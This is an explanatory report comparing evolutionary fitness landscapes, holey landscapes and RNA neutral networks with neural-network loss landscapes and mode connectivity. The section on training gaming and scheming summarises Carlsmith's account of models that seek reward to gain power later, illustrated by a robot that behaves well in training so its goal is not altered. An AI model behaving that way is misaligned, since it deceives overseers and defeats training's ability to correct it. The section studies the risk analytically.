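# Holey adaptive landscapes, neutral networks and mode connectivity in neural networks

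## What counts as a valley in a fitness landscape and in a loss landscape

A fitness landscape is a map of evolution in which each point is a possible genetic make-up of an organism, or genotype, and the height is the organism's reproductive success. A loss landscape is the corresponding map for a neural network, in which each point is a possible setting of the network's adjustable numbers and the height is the size of its errors. Both maps raise the worry that a process that moves in small steps, and keeps only the steps that help, could get stuck at a mediocre point because every neighboring point is worse. Evolutionary theorists have come to argue that this worry comes in large part from drawing the map in two dimensions, since well-adapted genotypes form connected networks in spaces with very many dimensions. Machine-learning researchers, working separately, have found that paths of low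 error often connect independently trained neural networks. Both findings bear on an argument in AI safety that a drop in reward might stop training from producing models that game their training.

### Wright's landscape

A genotype is an organism's sequence of genes, and a phenotype is the body, chemistry and behaviour that develop from it. A mutation changes the genotype, in the simplest case at a single position, or locus. Fitness measures how well an organism with a given genotype survives and reproduces in its environment. The Hamming distance between two genotypes is the number of loci at which they differ. If 0 and 1 stand for two variants of each gene, then 0110 and 0011 differ at the second and fourth loci, so the distance between them is 2. Genotype space is the set of all possible sequences of a given length, with sequences at distance 1 as neighbours. With L loci and two variants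 at each, the space contains 2^L genotypes, each with L neighbours.

The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the landscape at a genetics congress in 1932. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, went back to the original paper and found that Wright knew perfectly well how big the space was. Two variants at each of 1,000 loci already give about 10^301 genotypes, far more than there are particles in the universe, and Wright reckoned that a faithful picture would need some 9,000 dimensions. He drew it in two anyway, as a contour map with peaks and valleys, because his mentor E. M. East feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Pigliucci considers the drawing confusing at best. Nobody can pack genotypes side by side on a sheet of paper so that each one touches all of its one-mutation neighbours, and so it is unclear what the contour lines trace. (Other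 versions of the picture put gene frequencies or bodily traits on the horizontal axes. The version that resembles a neural network's landscape is the one whose points are single genotypes.)

Wright drew from this map what he called the problem of evolution. Selection carries a population up the nearest peak, but higher peaks may lie beyond a valley, and Wright wanted to know what could keep a species moving to better peaks. Biologists call this the peak-shift problem. Suppose that, with two loci, genotype 00 has fitness 1.0, genotype 11 has fitness 1.1, and the two intermediates, 01 and 10, have fitness 0.9. A population of 00 would be fitter as 11, but one mutation at a time it can only get there through 01 or 10. Mutants of either type leave fewer offspring than 00 individuals and usually die out before the other mutation occurs. Gavrilets (1998), in *A dynamical theory of speciation on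 holey adaptive landscapes*, describes the problem more generally as selection opposing any change away from the current peak.

Wright's own answer, the shifting-balance theory, relied on chance. In a small population, random changes in how common variants are, known as genetic drift, can make a slightly harmful variant common. In a species made up of many small local groups, drift will occasionally move a group off its peak to a point where selection carries it toward a higher one, and its descendants then spread by migration. Gavrilets finds this unsatisfactory, and Pigliucci reports that more than seventy years later biologists had still not settled how likely the process is. Pigliucci also asks why Wright saw moving between peaks as the central problem. If selection mostly removes what cannot survive, a population on a modest peak has no need to reach a higher one.

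### Weights, loss and the direction of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th of n examples, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between the two. The loss is the average penalty over all n examples. Each weight adds a dimension, so even a modest image classifier has a loss landscape with about a million dimensions.

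The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, repeatedly takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and changes the weights θ to θ − ηg, where the small number η sets the step size. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights and not on what lies beyond the next rise, just as selection acts only on the mutants that a population actually contains. Because each batch is a sample, a step can slightly increase the loss over all the examples. SGD can therefore get over small bumps, much as drift lets a small population lose a little fitness, so Wright's trap is a matter of degree in both settings.

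Developers use reinforcement learning in the later training of many AI models. A person, a second model or an automatic check gives the model's behaviour a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. High reward plays the same part as low loss. If loss is defined as negative reward, a loss landscape is a fitness landscape upside down, so SGD moves downhill where evolution moves uphill.

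Because fitness is maximized and loss is minimized, the word "valley" can be misleading. Sun and colleagues define a "spurious valley" as a connected region in which the loss stays below some level and which contains no point of lowest possible loss. Descent cannot leave such a region, so it corresponds to one of Wright's lower peaks. In the rest of this report, "valley" means a drop in fitness or reward, and "barrier" means a rise in loss.

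### Why one bad route does not make a valley

Suppose two summits stand at 2,000 and 2,400 metres. A walker who goes straight from the lower to the higher descends 900 metres into a gorge at 1,100 metres. But a curved ridge also joins the summits, and its lowest point is at 1,950 metres. A walker who can take any route can therefore avoid the gorge and descend at most 50 metres, or less if there is a better ridge.

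The same holds for genotypes. If the example above has a third locus, the population starts at 000 and the better genotype is 110. The direct routes through 100 and 010 still drop to 0.9. But if 001 and 011 have fitness 1.0 and 111 has fitness 1.1, the population can go from 000 to 001, 011, 111 and then 110. This takes four steps instead of two, and no step lowers fitness. The extra dimension removes the valley without changing the fitness of the four original genotypes. Pigliucci traces the idea of such "extra-dimensional" bypasses to a 1990 paper by Conrad. Wright, however, still held in 1988 that the true complexity of the landscape did not require changing his diagrams.

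So a valley between two good states is a drop that every available route has to pass through. For neural networks the same thought gives an exact definition. Let A and B be two settings of the weights and L the loss:

barrier(A, B) = min over all paths p from A to B of [highest loss on p] − max(L(A), L(B)).

The barrier between two trained networks with weights A and B is the lowest maximum loss over all continuous paths joining them, minus the loss of the worse endpoint. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) try to find the path with this lowest maximum in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. The linear barrier is the same quantity computed only along the straight line (1 − t)A + tB, as t runs from 0 to 1. It is easy to measure by computing the loss at enough points along the line. It is never smaller than the barrier and can be much larger.

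The linear barrier between two minima can be positive even when the barrier is zero, as in a toy network used by Sun and colleagues. The network has one hidden neuron and two weights, v and w, and its loss is (vw − 1)², which is zero whenever vw = 1. The points A = (2, ½) and B = (½, 2) are both minima. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 1.25, their product is about 1.56, and the loss is about 0.32, so the linear barrier is about 0.32. The barrier is zero because the curve vw = 1 joins A to B and the loss is zero all along it.

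The points A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1) also both have zero loss. Any path between them has to take v from positive to negative, and the loss is 1 when v = 0, so the barrier is 1. Sun and colleagues point out that every local minimum of this function is a global one, so a landscape with no bad local minima can still have barriers.

Adding a second hidden neuron, with weights v₂ and w₂ that start at zero, removes the barrier of 1. The loss becomes (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ − 1)². If v₁ = w₁ = cos φ and v₂ = w₂ = sin φ, the sum of the products is cos²φ + sin²φ, which is always 1. The loss therefore stays at zero as φ goes from 0 to 180 degrees and the first neuron's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). At 90 degrees, the first neuron's weights are zero and the second neuron produces the whole output.

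In real networks nobody can check every path. Draxler and colleagues note that in a space of few dimensions one can search a fine grid and find the best path exactly, but with millions of weights one has to start from some path and adjust it to lower the loss, and this procedure can end on a path that is worse than necessary. Any path that is found shows that the barrier is no higher than the highest loss along it, but a failed search is only weak evidence of a high barrier, since a better path may exist. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, following both gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of the two paths' maximum losses.

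### Existence, slope and time

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a path without a drop exists, whether the slope leads along it, and how long following it takes.

Whether a connecting path exists depends only on the landscape, and the barrier measures this. Whether SGD or a population would follow the path also depends on the process that moves them. On the curve vw = 1 the gradient is zero, so SGD could get from one end to the other only by undirected movement. A path with zero barrier can also include climbs. If A has loss 0.5 and B has loss 0.1, a path that falls to 0.2, climbs to 0.4 and falls again to 0.1 has zero barrier because it never rises above A, yet SGD could stop in the dip at 0.2. In biology, *A framework for evolutionary systems biology* describes a population that follows the steepest ascent to a saddle point, turns onto a ridge in another dimension, and continues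 upward. This works only if the right mutations can occur and the environment keeps the landscape stable for long enough.

Even a perfectly level path can take far too long to cross. Sun and colleagues split the error that remains after training into a part left because the algorithm stopped after a finite run and a part that would remain however long it ran. The shape of the landscape affects the second part and can leave the first unchanged. In evolution, according to Gavrilets, two isolated populations that drift without selection diverge by 2v loci per generation, where v is the chance that an individual carries a new mutation. If v is one in a thousand, they gain one difference every 500 generations and take about 50,000 generations to reach a distance of 100.

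### Training gaming and scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced models might behave well in training for the wrong reasons, shows why these distinctions matter for AI. Carlsmith calls a model a training gamer if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims to do well by some part of the process that assigns reward for the episode. The episode is roughly the period whose consequences training pressures the model to care about; training does not penalise the model for ignoring anything later. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer whose job is to make good widgets but who works for good performance reviews. Some training gamers would value the reward for its own sake, while schemers seek it to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems, and so need goals that reach beyond the episode. In the standard hypothetical example,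 a robot wants to go to place B but goes to place A during training, so that training does not alter its goal, and heads for B afterwards.

SGD could turn an ordinary model into a schemer only through many small changes to the weights, and Carlsmith notes a doubt about whether each change could improve reward. If every route between the two passed through models that earn less reward, training would tend to push the model back, and this valley would give some protection even if nobody could detect scheming. If even one route avoids the drop in reward, there is no such valley, and any protection has to come from the slope or from the length of the route.

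## Holey adaptive landscapes

The detour through a third locus in the last section depends on the fitness values chosen for the example. With other values, the extra genotypes could all have been as unfit as the two intermediates. A general claim about valleys requires an estimate of how often detours exist in landscapes that weren't designed to contain them. Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the fitness hypercube and the evolution of reproductive isolation*, made this estimate for an extremely simple landscape, in which genotypes are viable or inviable at random. They found that, with enough genes, viable genotypes can be very rare and still form one network that comes close to every point of genotype space.

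### Two thresholds in a random landscape

Gavrilets and Gravner model a genotype as a string of n bits, so there are 2^n genotypes, each with n neighbours. Each genotype is viable (fitness 1) with probability p and otherwise inviable (fitness 0). Viability is independent across genotypes, so the neighbours of a viable genotype are no more likely than any others to be viable. Two viable genotypes belong to the same cluster if a series of single mutations connects them through viable genotypes only. Gavrilets and Gravner compare the resulting landscape to a flat surface with many holes.

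A viable genotype has np viable neighbours on average. Each of these has n − 1 neighbours besides the starting genotype, and about np of them are viable in turn. The cluster therefore grows like a family in which each member has np children on average. If np is below 1, the generations shrink and the family dies out, after 1 + np + (np)² + … = 1/(1 − np) members on average. If np is above 1, the family can still die out early by chance, but it has some chance of growing without limit. So large clusters appear when p is above 1/n, the model's percolation threshold.

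The comparison with a family is not exact, because mutating locus 5 and then locus 9 gives the same genotype as mutating them in the other order. But this genotype counts twice only if both single mutants leading to it are viable, which is very unlikely when p is small. Mathematicians had already proved in 1994 that the argument gives the right threshold. According to *Percolation on fitness landscapes* (Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, 2007), the large families above the threshold merge into a single giant component of order 2^n/n in size, and every other cluster is far smaller. Below the threshold, even the largest cluster is only of order n in size.

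The same argument gives the share of viable genotypes that belong to the giant component. Let d be the probability that the family descended from a given genotype dies out. It dies out exactly when the families of all its children do. For small p the number of children follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, and averaging over that number gives

d = exp(λ(d − 1)).

If λ is at most 1, the only solution between 0 and 1 is d = 1. If λ is greater than 1, there is also a smaller solution d, and the giant component contains a fraction 1 − d of the viable genotypes.

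If n = 1000 and p = 0.002, a mutation in a viable genotype is lethal 99.8% of the time, and a viable genotype has 2 viable neighbours on average. One can solve d = exp(2(d − 1)) by starting from d = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. The first result, 0.135, is the probability that a viable genotype has no viable neighbours. The next two, 0.177 and 0.193, are the probabilities that the family has died out by the second and third generations. The results converge to about 0.203, so about 80% of viable genotypes belong to one connected network.

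The network is also close to every genotype. Any genotype has about 500,000 others two mutations away. About 1,000 of these are viable, and some 800 are in the giant component.

At p = 0.0005 a viable genotype has 0.5 viable neighbours on average. Its cluster has about 2 members on average, counting itself, and no giant component exists. A population can't leave its cluster without passing through a lethal genotype. Gavrilets and Gravner liken the change between the two regimes to a phase transition, such as water freezing. They also found that a single path typically connects two members of a cluster below the threshold, while many paths connect two members of the giant component.

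All viable genotypes together form one cluster only when p is above 1/2, a result that Gravner and colleagues credit to a 1979 paper by Toman. The main obstacle is isolated genotypes. A genotype is viable with probability p and has n inviable neighbours with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected number of viable genotypes with no viable neighbour is

2^n p(1 − p)^n = p(2(1 − p))^n.

This grows exponentially with n if 2(1 − p) > 1, that is, if p < 1/2, and shrinks exponentially if p > 1/2. With n = 1000 and p = 0.4, one expects about 6 × 10^78 isolated genotypes, although they make up a negligible share of the viable ones. At p = 0.6 one expects practically none, and a separate argument rules out larger detached clusters. Gravner and colleagues consider a p above 1/2 biologically unrealistic. It is also unnecessary for evolution, since a population only has to be on a large network and need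 not reach every viable genotype.

### Graded fitness, and how far up the network goes

Fitness in nature can also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose each genotype's fitness is drawn independently and uniformly from this range, and every genotype outside a narrow band, say from 0.700 to 0.702, counts as a hole. A genotype falls inside the band with probability 0.002, so with n = 1000 the earlier calculation applies unchanged, and 80% of the genotypes in the band form one network. The band's position doesn't affect the calculation, so any band wider than 1/n percolates. Gavrilets concludes that populations can change along such bands without crossing a valley.

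How much this matters to a population depends on its size. In *Holey Fitness Landscapes*, a post on his research, Østman notes that selection is ineffective on fitness differences smaller than 1/N in a population of N individuals. In a population of a few hundred, genotypes within a fitness band 0.002 wide are practically equivalent, and the population drifts among them. In a population of a million, selection would still favor the fitter ones.

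A population at 0.7 would not stay in its band anyway, because about 300 of its 1,000 neighbours are fitter. It would climb until it reached a local peak, a genotype with no fitter neighbour. In this landscape a genotype is fitter than all n of its neighbours with probability 1/(n + 1), so there are about 2^n/(n + 1) peaks. Wright expected "innumerable" peaks, while the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, in a 1931 letter described in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), guessed that true peaks are very rare. He reasoned that at most flat points, a function of many variables rises in some directions and falls in others. In the random landscape with n = 1000 both are right in a way, since only one genotype in 1,001 is a peak but there are about 10^298 peaks, which coexist with the connected bands.

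However, connection at one level of fitness doesn't provide a route to the fittest genotypes. This isn't apparent when fitness is uniformly distributed, because the best genotypes are then hardly better than the top 0.2%, which are connected. Suppose instead that fitness follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). With n = 1000, this chance falls to 1/n at x ≈ 6.9, so genotypes fitter than that are too rare to percolate and form only small clusters. But the best of the 2^1000 genotypes has a fitness of about 693. Deep valleys separate the exceptional genotypes in such a landscape. For example, the best of the 1,000 neighbours of a genotype with fitness 20 usually has a fitness of about 7, so a population at 20 would lose well over half its fitness with its first mutation.

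I don't think Gavrilets would need to dispute any of this. He considers the rugged landscape very useful for thinking about adaptation, and offers the holey landscape to explain how species form. In his account, local adaptation happens when selection quickly lifts a population out of a hole and onto the network. Over much longer periods, the population moves far through genotype space along the network while its fitness changes little. The model gives a reason to expect a lot of change at roughly constant fitness, but no reason to expect that evolution finds the best genotypes.

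### Continuous traits

Organisms also vary in continuous traits, such as size or the concentration of a protein. Gravner and colleagues describe an organism by n such traits, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and scatter equally high peaks at random through this space. A phenotype is viable if some peak lies within a small distance r of it in every trait. Each peak is therefore the center of a viable cube of side 2r, and two cubes overlap when their peaks differ by less than 2r in every trait. A peak connects directly to every other peak inside a cube of side 4r centered on it, which has 2^n times the volume of a viable cube.

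With an average of m peaks, the share of viable phenotypes is p ≈ m(2r)^n when the cubes are sparse, and each peak is connected to an average of m(4r)^n = 2^n p others. By the family argument, a giant component can form only if this average exceeds 1, and for large n that condition is also sufficient. The threshold for p is therefore about 1/2^n. With 20 traits, roughly one viable phenotype in a million is enough, compared with one in 20 for strings of 20 bits.

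With 20 traits, viable phenotypes may make up only a millionth of the space at the threshold, but reaching it can take an enormous number of separate peaks. If r = 0.05, m(4r)^n exceeds 1 only when there are more than 5^20 peaks, or about 95 trillion.

### When fitness is not random

The most obvious objection is that the holey model assigns fitness to genotypes at random. In reality, a mutation usually changes an organism little, so neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness. Østman points out that fit genotypes seem to cluster near other fit genotypes, though he was not sure that this makes the model useless. Random assignment could have made the network look better or worse connected than it would be in a more realistic landscape.

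Gravner and colleagues tested this by adding a phenotype between genotype and fitness. Each mutation has a small probability e/n of leaving the phenotype unchanged, so a genotype has e such neighbours on average. Genotypes connected by these mutations share a phenotype, and each phenotype, rather than each genotype, is viable with probability p. A viable genotype therefore has about e neighbours that are viable because they share its phenotype, and about np that are viable independently. When e is below 1, a giant component requires e + np > 1. With n = 1000 and e = 0.5, the threshold for p is 0.0005, half that of the uncorrelated model.

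More similarity can also make connection harder. When e is above 1, a single phenotype takes up a fixed share of all genotypes. Because it is only one phenotype, it is almost certainly inviable, and so is a large part of every genotype's neighbourhood. At e = 2 the requirement rises to np > 2.9, nearly three times the original. Gravner and colleagues derived these thresholds by a heuristic argument, and simulations with 10 to 20 loci gave curves of the same shape. They conclude that correlation can either help or hinder connection, and that connection is easiest near e = 1, between the two regimes.

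In another of their models, a genotype's viability depends on pairs of gene variants rather than on the genotype as a whole. Certain pairs are incompatible, and any genotype that contains one is inviable. Suppose there are three loci, each with variants 0 and 1, and the forbidden pairs are 0 at the first locus with 0 at the second, 1 at the second with 0 at the third, and 1 at the first with 1 at the second. Of the eight genotypes, only 011, 100 and 101 are viable. Here 100 and 101 are neighbours, but 011 is not a neighbour of either. Forbidding two more pairs, 0 at the first locus with 1 at the third and 1 at the first with 0 at the second, leaves no viable genotype.

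Suppose forbidden pairs are chosen at random, with an average of c per locus. If c is above 1 and the number of loci n is large, there is almost certainly no viable genotype. The average number of viable genotypes across landscapes is still enormous until c reaches about 2.77, because a few rare landscapes have so many. Gravner and colleagues take this as a warning against reasoning from averages when correlations are strong. The family argument also fails here, since it predicts a giant component at densities of forbidden pairs where there is almost certainly no viable genotype.

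Below c = 1, the viable genotypes are surprisingly well connected. With n = 1000 and c = 0.5, there are about 500 forbidden pairs. Gravner and colleagues show that at least about 250 of these share no locus with one another, and each of those rules out a quarter of the remaining genotypes. At most about one genotype in 10^31 is therefore viable, far less than the 1/n that the original model requires. Yet by their formula for the limit of large n, √((1 − c)e^c), all viable genotypes form a single cluster with a probability of about 91%. This happens because every viable genotype is connected to a large block of others in which at least 30% of the loci can vary freely.

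This doesn't carry over to all kinds of dependence. If the forbidden combinations involve three loci instead of two, methods from statistical physics suggest that the viable genotypes split into exponentially many clusters once there are more than about 4 forbidden combinations per locus. Gravner and colleagues describe this as a conjecture.

Requiring exactly equal fitness can also split a landscape that has essentially no valleys. In the simplest version of Stuart Kauffman's model, with no interaction between genes, each of 1,000 loci adds 0 or 1 to fitness depending on its own variant. About half of the loci add the same amount either way, so genotypes connected by mutations that leave fitness exactly the same form about 2^500 clusters of 2^500 genotypes each. But a population can move between clusters of equal fitness within a band two units wide, by losing one unit at one locus and gaining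 it back at another. That is a small loss, since the highest possible fitness is about 750.

### New species without a valley

Gavrilets and Gravner designed the model to explain how one species becomes two. Members of different species often cannot have healthy offspring together, and it's hard to see how evolution could produce this if every step has to be viable. Suppose a population with genotype 00 splits in two. A mutation at the first locus spreads in one half, which becomes 10, and a mutation at the second locus spreads in the other, which becomes 01. Both genotypes are fully fit, but 11 is lethal, so a hybrid that inherits both mutations dies. The lethal genotype is a hole in the landscape, and the two populations have reached opposite sides of it without passing through it. Gavrilets traces this two-gene explanation to Theodosius Dobzhansky's 1937 work and to similar ideas of William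 Bateson and Hermann Muller.

With many genes, holes of this kind are everywhere. Suppose that in the random landscape with n = 1000 and p = 0.002, a viable path of 10 different mutations connects two populations. An offspring that takes each of the 10 genes at random from one parent or the other can have any of 1,024 combinations. The 11 genotypes on the path, including the parents, are viable, and about 2 of the others are viable by chance, so about 99% of hybrids die. Gavrilets and Gravner conclude that a few substitutions are enough for a new species, and that a giant component contains at least of order n² species. Speciation takes so few substitutions largely because the model assumes that fitness is uncorrelated. Otherwise, hybrids of similar parents would do better.

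Gavrilets later studied how long the process takes, using a simpler rule that two individuals can have viable and fertile offspring only if they differ at no more than K loci. At the earlier example's rate of one difference every 500 generations, isolated populations with K = 20 would become separate species after about 10,000 generations. The populations must be isolated, or nearly so. If the effect of the rule itself is ignored, two groups of 100 that exchange 1% of their members each generation settle at an average of about 0.6 differences between them. Gavrilets nonetheless finds it plausible that populations with many subdivisions can speciate rapidly, and that several species can appear at once.

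Østman and Adami (2013), in *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes*, think that speciation would be harder without valleys, because the intermediate genotypes between two groups would be fit, and so would the hybrids. This doesn't follow if "intermediate" includes combinations off the path. In the example with 10 mutations, all nine genotypes on the path between the parents are viable, but only about one hybrid in a hundred has a viable genotype.

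Their other doubts are harder to answer. They counted peaks in a version of Kauffman's model where each gene interacts with 8 others, and the number of peaks grew exponentially as they increased the number of genes from 21 to 30. They take Gavrilets to claim that peaks disappear with more dimensions, but they saw no sign of this. The random landscape shows that a growing number of peaks is compatible with a connected network somewhat below them, so the count does not refute the holey picture, though it does show that "peaks disappear" is too strong. They also found that high peaks lie close to other high peaks, with shallow, narrow valleys between them.

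They also doubt that populations would use the level paths even where these exist. In a simulation, a population of 100 could reach a target genotype by two mutations, the first of which lowered fitness from 1 to 0.7, or by a longer series of neutral mutations. The population usually crossed the valley unless mutations were so rare that each one spread or vanished before the next occurred. It could cross because a few less fit individuals can survive long enough for one of their offspring to gain the second mutation. If valleys are that easy to cross, the level paths explain less than Gavrilets hoped, but Wright's problem is also less serious. The simulated valley was only one mutation wide, so the result is little evidence about wide ones.

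In a post, Østman tested the approximation that treats every unfit genotype as a hole. He simulated populations on a two-dimensional grid with square holes, where genotypes in the holes were either 10% less fit or lethal. At a very high mutation rate, the population moved through the shallow holes almost as if they weren't there, while the lethal ones impeded it. At a tenth of that rate, evolution was so slow that he could not tell the dynamics of the two cases apart. He notes that a two-dimensional grid is a poor test of a theory about thousands of dimensions. The approximation seems safest when holes are deep and mutations are rare.

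### Whether to keep the picture

Some philosophers of biology have concluded that the landscape metaphor itself is the problem. Kaplan (2008), in *The end of the adaptive landscape metaphor?*, argues that biologists should abandon the metaphor rather than try to repair it, and rely directly on the results of formal models, even where these are hard to grasp intuitively. His criticism includes the holey landscape, which was meant to replace a misleading picture.

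The random-viability model supports him to some extent. Drawn on paper, a holey landscape looks like a sheet with some holes that one can walk around. On a square grid, where each cell has four neighbours, a connected network appears only when at least about 59% of the cells are viable. A drawing with 99.8% of the cells missing would show scattered dots, with no sign that 80% of the viable genotypes in the model are connected. The picture correctly suggests a connected network, but for the wrong reason. The network is connected because each genotype has many neighbours, which a drawing on paper cannot show.

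Others are less ready to reject the adaptive landscape. Calcott (2008), in *Assessing the fitness landscape revolution*, replies that moving between peaks is not central to every question biologists have used landscapes to study, so the landscape's failure on that problem need not count against its other uses. Plutynski (2008), in *The rise and fall of the adaptive landscape?*, tries to reconcile the charge that the landscape is incoherent with the view that it has been an important tool for proposing and testing hypotheses.

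Biologists have mostly kept the word "landscape" but changed what it refers to. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) define a fitness landscape as a map from a discrete set of genotypes to fitness, a mathematical function that requires no drawing. They review large connected networks of genotypes with the same phenotype, but still treat Wright's worry that a population may get stuck on a low peak as a key concern. Whether this happens on any particular landscape remains an open question, and the answer depends on which genotypes are fit.

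## Neutral networks and uphill paths between genotypes

For a few real molecules, biologists know a good deal about which genotypes are fit. Programs can predict the shape of every short RNA sequence, and laboratories have measured nearly all combinations of mutations at a handful of positions in several proteins. The RNA predictions support the idea of large connected networks, with one important exception. The protein measurements bear on the harder question of whether a population can climb from an ordinary genotype to a very good one without losing fitness on the way.

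### Protein space

The argument that working genotypes must form a network was first made about proteins, long before Gavrilets. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, and its gene determines their order. In 1969 Salisbury objected that the possible chains vastly outnumber the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth, so mutation should almost never produce one that works. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, answered by comparing protein evolution to a word game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must also be a word. For example, WORD can become GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE.

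Maynard Smith compared proteins to words, with amino acids as letters and useless proteins as nonsense words. He thought populations crossed valleys of useless proteins too rarely to matter, so he concluded that if evolution works by natural selection, single substitutions must be able to lead from one working protein to another across a continuous network. He thought proteins resembled four-letter English words rather than eight-letter words, which form small islands surrounded by nonsense. Some proteins could still be isolated from the network, as ALSO and ALTO are among four-letter words.

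He also gave a condition for the network to exist, fN > 1, where N is the number of proteins one substitution away from a working protein and f is the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. This is the family argument of the last section with fN in place of np. A chain of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 possible substitutions, but under the genetic code a single mutation can produce only about 1,000 of them, so f must exceed about 1/1,000.

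Unlike p in the random landscape, f describes only the neighbours of a working protein. A protein that differs from a working one by a single amino acid is much more likely to work than a random chain, so the share of all chains that work can be far below 1/1,000. Salisbury's calculation gives the chance that a random chain works, whereas mutation mostly produces chains next to ones that already do. Maynard Smith did not measure f. He first inferred that fN exceeds 1 from the fact that proteins had evolved, and by 1970 he could add evidence that many substitutions make little difference. He left open whether all existing proteins belong to one network and how the first proteins arose.

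A later experiment gives a rough idea of f. *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (Schaper, Johnston and Louis, 2011) describes work by Lunzer's group on an enzyme whose versions in two species of bacteria differ at 168 positions. The group introduced these differences one at a time into the *E. coli* version. They found that 63 were harmful, and the other 105, more than 60%, apparently were not. The sample is biased, since each of these amino acids already occurred in a working enzyme. But the 63 harmful ones work well in the other species, so their effect must depend on the rest of the chain. Geneticists call this dependence epistasis.

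### Many sequences, few shapes

RNA suits the study of neutral networks because one molecule is both genotype and phenotype. The genotype is its sequence of bases (A, U, G and C), which enzymes can copy. The molecule also folds back on itself, because G pairs with C, A with U, and G with U. The pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure or shape, is the phenotype. Programs predict the shape by searching for the pattern with the lowest free energy.

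Schuster, Fontana and colleagues used such a program in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* and found that there are many more sequences than shapes, and that a few shapes are common while most are rare. In *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, Schuster and Fontana give an example small enough to check completely. About 1.07 billion sequences of 30 bases contain only G and C, and they fold into 218,820 shapes, an average of about 4,900 sequences per shape. The 10.4% of shapes with more than the average number of sequences account for 93.4% of all the sequences. For sequences of 100 bases, their formula gives at most about 10^24 shapes, compared with 10^60 sequences.

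Sequences with the same shape are scattered almost at random, so every common shape can be found fairly close to any sequence. Two random sequences of 100 bases differ at about 75 positions, but Schuster and Fontana report that 15 mutations are enough on average to reach any common shape.

Many sequences with the same shape are also neighbours. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. Because common shapes have so many sequences, their networks can extend across most of sequence space. *Neutral Networks of Sequence to Shape Maps* (Jin, Qin and Reidys, 2007) proves that, for a simplified kind of folding, exponentially many shapes have networks whose diameter equals the sequence length.

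### One network or many

When do all the sequences with a given shape form a single network? The count of isolated genotypes that gave a threshold of 1/2 for two variants per locus also works for an alphabet of k letters, where a sequence of length n has (k − 1)n neighbours. If each sequence has the shape with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of isolated ones is

k^n p(1 − p)^((k−1)n) = p[k(1 − p)^(k−1)]^n.

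This shrinks to zero as n grows if the quantity in square brackets is below 1, which means

p > 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)).

The threshold falls from 1/2 for two letters to about 0.37 for the four bases of RNA and about 0.15 for the 20 amino acids, because a sequence has more neighbours when the alphabet is larger and so is less likely to be isolated. Random-graph theory gives the same formula for neutral networks, where p is the average fraction of a sequence's neighbours that have the same shape.

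In samples of sequences of 100 bases, about a third of a sequence's neighbours keep its shape when all four bases are allowed, just below the required 0.37. With only G and C, about 8% do, far below the 0.5 required for two letters. A giant component is still possible in both cases, because it needs only slightly more than one neutral neighbour per sequence, and there are about 100 with four letters and 8 with two. Neutral paths in which every step leads further from the start typically change more than 95 of the 100 positions with four letters, but only about 45 with two.

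The random model ignores how bases pair, though. Single mutations can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then A–U, or C–G into U–G and then U–A, without breaking the pair. But no series of single mutations can turn any of the first three pairs into any of the last three without breaking the pair. Changing the G of a G–C pair to C, for example, leaves two Cs, which do not pair. Each pair in a shape thus divides the shape's sequences into two groups, so a shape with m pairs should have about 2^m separate networks.

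Schaper and colleagues tested this by folding every sequence of 15 bases. The 431 shapes had 12,526 separate networks, an average of 29 each, and most shapes had several large networks with none dominant. The number of networks per shape does not depend directly on sequence length, but longer sequences form more pairs. Transfer RNA, a molecule of about 76 bases that cells use to build proteins, has a shape with about 20 pairs, so by this argument it should have about a million networks.

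If a whole base pair can change in one step, most of the separate networks merge, and Schaper and colleagues found that most common shapes then have one dominant network. The random-graph model allows such steps, and so do Schuster and Fontana, who describe neutral networks as connected by one or at most two point mutations. How connected RNA is therefore depends on how often two matching mutations occur together, which Schaper and colleagues expect to be very rare when selection is strong and mutations are infrequent. They also find that mixing the genes of two parents seldom helps, because it can put offspring on a network that neither parent occupies only if the population is already spread over several networks.

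### New shapes at the edge of a network

Moving along a neutral network does not change fitness, but it can bring fitter genotypes within reach. Schuster and Fontana explain this with a game played on two boards. A player moves a stone on a board of genotypes, and some unknown mechanism moves a second stone on a board of phenotypes. Only the second stone's position determines the payoff. Suppose that no available move would increase the payoff. If every move lowers it, the player is stuck. If some moves leave the phenotype unchanged, the player can go to a new square with new neighbours, one of which may have a higher payoff.

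In *Shaping Space* (1998), the same two researchers measured how many new shapes such moves bring within reach. They took 5,051 sequences with the shape of transfer RNA and folded all 1,151,628 of their single mutants. They compared only the arrangement of stems and loops, ignoring their sizes. About 39% of the mutants kept the original arrangement, and the rest had 5,881 different arrangements among them. A sequence of 76 bases has 228 single mutants, so a population that stayed at one sequence could reach at most 228 arrangements.

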